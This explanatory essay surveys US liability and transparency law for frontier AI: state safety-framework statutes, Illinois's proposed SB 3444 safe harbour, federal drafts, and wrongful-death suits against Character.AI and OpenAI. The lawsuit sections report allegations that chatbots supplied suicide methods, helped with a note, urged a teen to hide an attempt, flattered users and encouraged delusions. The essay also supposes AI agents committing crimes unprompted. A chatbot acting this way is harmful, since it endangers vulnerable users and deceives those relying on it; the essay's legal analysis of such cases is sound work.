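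The main addition in Illinois is an annual audit, in which an auditor examines the developer's internal controls and identifies any material departures from the framework requirements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

Legislators softened all three laws through amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments had cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original New York figures equal the 10% and 30% that SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million training run. In Illinois, the Daily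 Herald reported, legislators used an amendment to add the clause barring private suits.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

### How much a $1 million fine matters

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, just large enough to face these fines, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost up to $10 million if it involved a $100 million training run, and up to $100 million if it involved a $1 billion run. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was 1,500 times the maximum fine for failing to publish a safety framework.

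But developers can owe SB 53's smaller fine even if no one is injured. Suppose a company skips a safety test that its framework promised for a $100 million model, and there is a 1% chance that this causes an injury and results in the maximum penalty under SB 1047. The expected penalty under SB 1047 is $100,000. If the attorney general has a 50% chance of discovering the skipped test and obtaining the maximum fine under SB 53, the expected fine is $500,000. For a $1 billion model, the expected penalty under SB 1047 rises to $1 million, more than the expected fine under SB 53.

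The comparison depends heavily on whether the state finds out about violations. California has no compulsory audit, so the attorney general must rely largely on published documents and whistleblowers. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risk, but an amendment removed contractors from that protection.

Even a fine that the company is certain to pay may be too small to deter a violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $42 million a month. If finishing the test would delay a launch and cost the company 3% of one month's revenue, or about $1.25 million, paying the fine is cheaper. A large developer is more likely to comply to avoid a public enforcement action, or to avoid creating evidence for a later lawsuit, than to avoid the fine.

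### How a violation can return in an injury suit

An injured person can't sue for a violation of these laws but may be able to use it as evidence in a negligence suit. Such evidence carries weight when the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and according to van der Merwe and colleagues, a court may treat it as conclusive. In California, the Evidence Code creates a presumption of carelessness in such cases, which the defendant can rebut. In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is generally negligence in itself. Illinois courts treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can also rebut.

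SB 53 and the RAISE Act still allow injury suits under existing law. Both state that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. Neither makes compliance a defence to an injury suit. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill, would shield some developers that publish safety documents. The RAISE Act confirms that a large developer may blame someone else for the harm, such as a criminal who misused the model.

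Morrison Foerster mentions that Illinois's SB 315 bars private suits under the act, but does not mention a clause about other claims. Such a bar does not ordinarily abolish negligence claims, but a defendant could argue that legislators who ruled out private enforcement did not want violations of the act to decide private cases.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It skips the test to meet a launch date, and a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. The victims' families can't collect the fine, but they can argue that the developer broke a law meant to prevent this kind of disaster. They would still have to prove causation, including that the terrorist needed the model's help.

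The same violation would be much less useful to parents whose child died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Because SB 53 addresses incidents that harm more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, a judge could easily decide that it was not meant to prevent individual deaths. Publishing a framework late would also be weak evidence, because the delay is unlikely to have injured anyone.

Other parts of SB 53 may still help claimants. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", so a claimant could cite the lack of one as evidence of carelessness. Developers must keep redacted information from published documents for five years, so it should still exist if a claimant sues within that time. But incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so a victim may learn of an earlier incident only after starting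 a lawsuit.

The prospect of damages gives developers a stronger incentive to comply, especially when regulators would struggle to detect a violation. It can also encourage them to do more than the statute requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has said otherwise.

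### Training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 regulates inputs by requiring developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to post documentation about their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and has no size threshold, so it covers startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

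The training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires can help rights holders decide which developers to investigate, though the law does not make any data unlawful to use. The summaries are far less informative than the catalogues that identified individual books in *Bartz*. They are even less useful for safety, because a developer can accurately report training on scientific papers without revealing whether it removed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens.

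### The federal proposals of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would replace some of these state laws with a national standard. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed organisations to audit them twice a year. The federal attorney general and, in some circumstances, state attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

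The draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, meaning what a developer does before deployment. DLA Piper concluded that this could displace all three frontier laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the effect more mildly, saying the draft would "federalize" the state laws and let state attorneys general enforce the national versions. AB 2013 would lose its force, and no equivalent would apply to small developers. The block would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

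Injury suits would continue, because the draft preserves common-law remedies, including product liability claims. It also preserves state laws that apply once a model is in use. The federal government would therefore take over most process duties, while liability for harm would stay with the states. An injured person could probably still cite a breach of the federal duties as evidence of negligence.

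Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to two House committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties much like those in the June draft, with outside verification only for the very largest developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports. The bill is a separate text, so the June draft's terms on state laws and injury suits do not automatically apply to it. Restrepo says the choice between a single national standard and state laws is the question that has stalled federal AI policy for years.

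Senate negotiators have discussed going further. Reuters reported in September that a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, although the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of September 14, the senators had not published the text.

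If the final bill preserves state negligence law, a breach of this federal duty of care would be useful evidence in injury suits. But if the bill's override of state law extends to negligence claims, and only the government can enforce the new duty, injured people could lose their current right to sue for negligence.

### Whether better documents make safer models

The case for documentation is that it makes a company commit to a plan before commercial pressure builds. An engineer who objects to a rushed launch can point to a published promise, and the company risks a fine if it breaks the promise or lies about keeping it. Outside researchers can compare frameworks and criticise weak ones. Some evidence from other industries suggests that compulsory planning can reduce harm.

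But SB 53 sets no standard for a developer's framework. Suppose one developer promises three rounds of testing for biological risks and completes two, while another promises "appropriate" testing and completes one. The first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the second tested less but may have broken nothing. A lawyer for either company would sensibly advise it to promise less next time. A developer can also weaken an existing framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

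SB 1047 would have given developers less room to do this. A protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check, and courts could have compared it with those of similar developers. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care, regardless of what their protocols said. Negligence law can still put some pressure on developers to write specific plans, since a court may find a vague plan careless even if it satisfies SB 53. But this normally happens only after someone has been hurt.

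The Illinois audit is valuable because it can catch a company that publishes one plan and follows another. But it mainly checks compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass it easily. Under the draft Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would assess whether a framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum standards. An auditor would then have grounds to fail a developer that fully followed an inadequate plan.

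## Illinois SB 3444: publish safety reports and escape suits over catastrophes

Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded an AI developer from liability for a catastrophe if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A rule like this, which frees a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, is called a safe harbour. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish much the same documents but do not affect injury suits. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and it never reached a vote. It is still a useful case for considering what developers should have to do in return for a safe harbour.

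### What the bill offered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also occur because someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model does something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A chemical attack that injured ten people would fall outside the definition, so the victims could sue as usual.

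To qualify for protection, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and, when it released the model, a transparency report. In the protocol, the developer had to summarise how it tests for critical harms, what results it would treat as dangerous, what safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased weights. It also had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could answer that it wouldn't. In the transparency report, it had to summarise the test results and what it did about any risks it found. Developers could redact trade secrets from both documents.

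The developer also needed to have followed its protocol before release, but the bill did not require it to continue afterwards. A company that promised to monitor for misuse and then stopped would have kept its protection.

Some developers could have qualified with even less. A company needed no new documents for a model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI had asked for something similar in California in August 2025, in a letter to Governor Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

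Developers could also have qualified for protection from these suits by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so Illinois would probably have given up its residents' right to sue in return for documents that California already required.

### A careless developer and 150 deaths

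Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model. In its protocol, the company promises to test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons. The staff run the test only in English, although researchers have shown that a model's safeguards can fail in other languages. The model passes, and the company publishes the result and releases the model. A terrorist group then gets instructions from the model in another language and makes a pathogen that kills 150 people in Illinois.

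Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested more languages. If they also proved causation and a court awarded a hypothetical $5 million per death, the company would owe $750 million.

Under SB 3444, the families would recover nothing from the company. The model is expensive enough to be covered, and 150 deaths from a biological weapon are a critical harm. The company published both documents and ran the test it had promised. The families' only remaining option against the company would be to prove recklessness, which generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, but nobody at the company had thought about other languages. They could sue the terrorists, but the terrorists are unlikely to be able to pay $750 million, and the bill set up no compensation fund.

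If the pathogen had killed 99 people, the families could have sued for $495 million, but at 100 deaths the company's liability would have dropped to zero. Harm liability is supposed to give a developer more reason to prevent larger disasters, and SB 3444 would have removed that reason for the largest ones. The bill also didn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, as SB 53 does, so a developer facing many smaller claims could have tried to combine them to reach 100 deaths.

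The company would have lost its protection if its staff had skipped the promised test. But the bill treated a developer that took the EU or federal route as having met the conditions, so on a literal reading, such a company could have skipped the test and still been protected.

The recklessness condition would have given developers another reason to avoid tests that might reveal dangers. A developer with a weak protocol would be less likely to produce a report of a danger it then ignored, and the weak protocol would protect it just as well as a strong one.

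### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's global affairs team testified in favour and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Spokesperson Jamie Radice said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

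Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261. According to the official synopsis (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3261*), that bill would require developers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan, and it provides for outside audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties. Munis reported that developers would also be liable for some injuries to children, but the synopsis does not mention this liability.

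Weil, a law professor, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, objected that the defendant's state of mind usually doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities. Lior's argument assumes that courts would treat frontier AI like explosives, which they have not done. But the criticism of the low standard is sound without that assumption, because SB 3444 would have excused even ordinary carelessness, for which almost any other company can be sued.

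PPC Land reports that Cunningham had told Politico by mid-April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. In May OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer said that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbour.

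This account of the earlier support is hard to accept. SB 3444 did not require anyone to publish anything, but only made publication a condition for protection. Without the safe harbour, the bill would have contained very little to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

OpenAI's retreat seems genuine. Its May newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*, endorsed SB 315, including the bill's independent audits. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed safety frameworks, incident reports and audits as the measures OpenAI wanted states to adopt, with no liability shield. Lehane also argued for federal testing that would prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward", so OpenAI still prefers process duties to after-the-fact liability.

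The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, and the Illinois General Assembly recorded no vote on it. SB 315 also replaced SB 3261, whose sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, switched to SB 315 after negotiations that exposed what she called "red lines", according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). SB 315 kept the audits but left out the child protection plan.

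### Why following the rules is not usually a defence

SB 3444 would have departed sharply from ordinary American product law, in which meeting a safety regulation does not by itself defeat a claim. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, violating a safety regulation makes a product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. A jury may consider compliance but can still find a compliant product defective.

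Diana Levine lost an arm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's warning label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court still let her keep an award of more than $6 million. The usual justification for holding a manufacturer liable despite regulatory approval is that regulations set a minimum and can fall out of date, while the manufacturer keeps learning about its product. This applies especially to AI developers, who may discover a new way around a model's safeguards weeks after publishing a protocol.

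Some regulatory approvals do block lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state claims over the design of medical devices that have gone through the FDA's full approval process. The Court noted that the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker part that reached the market through a faster review, in which the FDA spent about 20 hours and mainly checked that a device was similar to an older one.

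The Court was interpreting a particular statute, so these cases don't settle what an AI law should say. But the difference between them is a sensible one for legislators to copy. SB 3444 would have given developers broader protection than the maker of a fully approved device receives, without requiring any official to review their models.

### Certification in return for protection

Safe harbours have a better justification than SB 3444 suggests. Protection could make developers less reluctant to run tests that might produce evidence against them. It could also make their legal exposure more predictable, since juries in different states may disagree about what counts as reasonable testing.

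Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to set safety standards, and developers could volunteer to be audited against them. Certification would protect developers from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models. Ball argues that specialist private bodies can revise technical standards faster than legislatures or courts. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026, more than a year after the proposal.

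| | SB 3444 | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Publish a protocol and a report; follow the protocol until release | Meet a private body's safety and security standards |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless a victim sues | The private body, which the government licenses and audits |
| Which claims the law blocks | Those over catastrophes, including ones a model causes by itself | Those over other people's misuse, whatever the size of the harm |
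| What ends the protection | Intent or recklessness; missing documents; breaking the protocol before release | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence; loss of the certificate |
| Who can still be made to pay | Anyone else at fault | The person who misused the model |

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, follows a similar plan. Under the original bill, the state attorney general would choose private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models, and could withdraw their authority. Certification would help protect developers from suits over customers' misuse. Connecticut's legislature has been more cautious. According to Transformer, it passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems.

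In the example of the 150 deaths, Ball's auditors could have asked why the company tested only in English and withheld the certificate until it tested other languages. This makes the deaths less likely than under SB 3444. If the auditors had missed the problem too, the families would be no better off, because the terrorists misused the model and the developer was only careless, so the safe harbour would apply. Under Ball's proposal, the developer could still be held liable when no one has misused the model, such as when an AI agent attacks a hospital without being instructed to. SB 3444 would protect the developer in that case too if the damage was large enough.

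### Making the exchange sound

Developers would choose which private auditing body to join and presumably pay its fees, so a lenient body could attract more business. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose sellers were paying them. Ball answers that the government can revoke the licence of a body that ignores violations. This would work only if the government employed people who could recognise a poor audit and officials were willing to close a body that several large developers depended on.

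A certificate must also be easy enough to lose that the developer keeps meeting its standards. Suppose a company stops monitoring for misuse in March, an attack happens in May and the auditor withdraws the certificate in June. If withdrawal affects only later injuries, the company is still protected from claims over the attack that its own lapse made possible. A better rule would let the May victims sue if they could show that the company was already breaking the standards.

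Neither change helps people injured by a developer that followed all the rules. PPC Land reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested to Politico that states could require AI companies to carry insurance, which would push insurers to estimate the risks. The nuclear industry has insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil warned against copying the nuclear system without its safety regulation, because experts know much more about preventing reactor accidents than AI disasters.

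A legislature could combine insurance with a safe harbour by requiring $1 billion of cover and protecting certified developers only from claims above that amount. The 150 families could then collect their $750 million if they proved negligence, and the insurer would have reason to ask about testing in other languages before setting the premium.

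## The chatbot suicide lawsuits: harm as the trigger, the safety process as the evidence

The injury suits that AI developers now face involve far smaller harms than the catastrophes SB 3444 covered. Most concern one person, and many concern someone who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The suits over these deaths are harm liability claims, since the family can sue only because of the death, but the families argue largely about how the company designed, tested and monitored the chatbot. None of the cases described here has produced a verdict, so nearly all of the allegations are unproven.

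### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals, and he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license their company's model.

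In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore took the facts from Garcia's account and made no finding about why her son died. According to Garcia, he withdrew from his family, left the basketball team and saw a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app.

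The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability could not apply. Courts rarely treat words or ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product only for claims about its design.

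That distinction will be hard to maintain, because a chatbot's replies result from the developer's training choices, and a lawyer can therefore describe almost any harmful reply as a design defect. Conway moved towards accepting this when she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged defects.

On negligence, the companies argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide because they did not have custody of the boy the way a hospital has custody of a patient. Conway found no authority for treating control over an app as custody. But Florida law requires anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it to take care, and she held that releasing the app met that test. As evidence that the risk was foreseeable, she cited allegations that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Google had refused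 in 2021 to release the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety policies. Google's record of internal caution thus helped Garcia's case at an early stage, even though Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

Conway also declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits but warned that early wins like this might offer plaintiffs "false hope".

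The case never tested that prediction. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google told the court they had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they settled with several other families at about the same time. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders don't know what the companies paid or whether they promised any changes to the app. Other developers therefore can't use *Garcia* to estimate the cost of a missing age check, the way they can use *Bartz* to estimate the cost of a pirated book. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

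### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later talked to it about his mental health. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, helped with a note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. According to Fortune (2025), they blamed his death on "deliberate design choices" in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, particularly its human-like manner and its tendency to flatter and agree with users.

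The Raines are suing for both product liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their product liability claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2025).

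In October 2025, Adam's family added a more serious accusation. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, says that OpenAI twice removed suicide safeguards before Adam's death to keep users engaged, and cites OpenAI's policy documents. The family's lawyers said this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. TIME (2025) reported that the change could increase the damages, but the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

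OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer of November 2025. It said that Adam had a history of suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission. The permission argument is weak if, as the Raines allege, OpenAI did little to identify minors. The argument about his history is stronger because it bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death.

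No jury has heard the Raines' case. In February 2026 a judge in the same San Francisco court granted a petition to coordinate 12 similar suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December the group, which is before Judge Ethan Schulman, had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would settle that question by declaring AI systems products.

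### How a testing schedule becomes evidence

Like other chatbot suicide lawsuits, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overrode OpenAI's safety staff to launch GPT-4o sooner, and that the company cut months of safety tests to one week. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the tests into about a week. OpenAI replied at the time that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

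Nobody could have sued OpenAI in tort over the schedule alone. But if a family sues over a death and the judge lets the case proceed, their lawyers can demand internal documents such as launch emails and safety reports. They can use the schedule to argue that a reasonable developer would have tested longer.

The schedule can also support punitive damages. California law requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. To make a company pay, the plaintiff must usually show that a senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it, so the accusation against Altman personally matters. If a junior engineer had shortened the tests without telling anyone, OpenAI might still be negligent but would be much less likely to owe punitive damages.

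OpenAI answers with the same kind of evidence. In *Raine*, according to a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, it cited its testing before and after each model's release and the updates it makes in response. A jury would therefore have to examine what OpenAI tested, how long the testing took and what it did with the results. That review would be more thorough than California's SB 53 requires, but it would take place after a death.

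The allegation about the single week has a weakness, because the tests the Post described were meant to detect catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Several more weeks of them might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o behaved with a suicidal teenager. According to Mashable, OpenAI has said that its safeguards may degrade in long conversations, so a more useful test would have simulated weeks of emotional conversation with a vulnerable user. The families would have a stronger negligence case if they could show that OpenAI never ran such a test, or ran one and ignored the result.

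The accusation that OpenAI removed safeguards avoids this difficulty. If an earlier rule would have made ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide methods, a jury can compare what happened with what the rule required. The Raines also allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped it. If so, the monitoring records would help prove that OpenAI could have known about the danger. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should publish fewer rules and keep fewer logs, though the best evidence on whether lawsuits discourage testing comes from older industries.

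### The finished design and the procedure behind it

The families claim both product liability and negligence, so a jury may have to judge the same chatbot under two sets of instructions. Ramakrishnan argues that jurors are told to examine the finished design under product law, but the procedure the company followed under negligence. California's standard jury instructions show the difference. The design-defect instruction below is the state's risk-benefit test, an alternative to its consumer-expectations test.

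| | Design defect | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What jurors judge | The product's design | The company's conduct |
| What the family must prove | The company made, distributed or sold the product, and its design was a substantial factor in the harm | The company failed to use reasonable care, and this was a substantial factor in the harm |
| What the company must prove | The benefits of the design outweigh its risks | Nothing on whether it took care |
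| What jurors consider | How serious and likely the harm was; whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost and what its disadvantages would be | What a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation |

The design-defect instruction greatly helps families because it requires the company to justify its design. The 1998 restatement instead puts the burden of proof on the claimant, who may have no inside knowledge of the company.

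Suppose a developer spends six months thoroughly testing a companion chatbot, finds nothing wrong and releases it. The chatbot then encourages a user's delusions, and the user is hurt. In a negligence claim, the testing is a good defence. Under the design-defect instruction it may not help, because the jury could decide that the chatbot's risks outweighed its benefits however carefully the developer had tested it. OpenAI's testing record therefore helps its defence more if courts treat ChatGPT as a service, which may be one reason OpenAI argues that it is one.

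Ramakrishnan accepts that some injuries can be described as design problems. If a developer's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) told the model to please users above all, jurors could sensibly call the prompt part of the design. But a developer discovers most of a model's behaviour through training rather than choosing it directly. A model with a faultless system prompt could still have a hidden tendency that proper testing would have revealed. Asking jurors about the cost of an "alternative design" would then be an indirect way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan worries that this would confuse jurors or lead them to give the testing too little weight.

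Catherine Sharkey, a leading academic supporter of product liability for AI, sees less of a problem. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she argues that a claimant can use a developer's choices, including how it cleaned its training data and tested its models, to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees that claimants can do this but thinks the product framework will sometimes distort the importance of those choices.

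Sharkey's view seems workable in the suicide cases. The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide. Jurors can compare a chatbot that does this with one that doesn't, weighing the lives it might save against the harm to users who need to talk, without first deciding how many weeks of testing were enough. Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger where nobody can describe the safer design in advance, as when an AI agent commits a crime that its developer never imagined.

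Product law also leaves gaps where a developer has not sold or commercially distributed the model. Ramakrishnan gives several examples:

- **Stolen weights.** An employee steals a dangerous model from a badly protected server and uses it to kill people. Negligence law can still apply, and Florida's highest court has held that an organisation with anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft.
- **A copy given to a tester.** A developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release and gives one copy to an outside organisation for testing, without checking that organisation's security. A criminal who works there steals it.
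- **Internal use.** A company keeps a model for itself and has it sell other products on message boards. The model endorses one man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks him.

Poor monitoring raises a different problem because the failure occurs after release. Even if the model is well designed, the developer's employees may fail to notice that a user is adapting it for crime. Examining the product's design would not reveal that failure.

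A weakness of negligence law is that the victim must show what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts borrow product law's malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. If a model did something that would be a crime or a serious wrong for a person to do, the victim's case could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Endorsing a user's plainly psychotic beliefs could qualify. A family could then get to trial without first finding the missing test, and the developer would have a strong reason to produce its records. This is a proposal, and courts would still have to adopt it.

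### Proving that the chatbot made the difference

A family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death and, in a negligence claim, that it did so because the company was careless. Both are hard to prove in a suicide case, because the person may have been ill, isolated or under treatment. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some of them would have died however ChatGPT responded, so a death after such conversations does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. But with so many users at risk, even a small harmful effect could cause many deaths.

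The transcripts help more than most evidence in suicide cases because they record what the person and the chatbot said. They can show whether the chatbot discouraged the person from seeking help or supplied information the person didn't have, but not what the person would have done with a safer chatbot or no chatbot.

A plaintiff who sues over a missing warning must also show that a warning would have prevented the harm. Under Florida law, a parent who ignored a warning or already knew the danger would lose. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway ruled that she did not need to allege a history of obeying warnings. Some courts go further and presume that people would have followed an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan gives this as another example of judges relaxing the proof of causation.

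Strong evidence of carelessness can also make a court more lenient about causation. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court made the shipping company pay full damages. By analogy, a family that proved OpenAI had knowingly skipped an important test might face fewer questions about what the test would have found. Evidence about process could therefore help prove causation as well as fault. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would make much difference, since judges might examine causation more closely once fault no longer mattered.

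When the user hurts someone else, the dispute is about what the company could have known. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To rebut this defense, the plaintiff will need to know how OpenAI monitors conversations and what its systems flagged.

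### The attorneys general

State governments can avoid part of the causation problem. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. The eight states have the same lawyers, and long passages in their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

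The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public by calling ChatGPT safe. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, which adds a form of input liability to the suits. None of these allegations has gone to trial.

State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that the claim injured a particular person. Iowa, for example, may not have to show that ChatGPT caused anyone's death if it can show that OpenAI misled Iowans about the risk. The states' examples of injury then serve as evidence that the safety claims were false.

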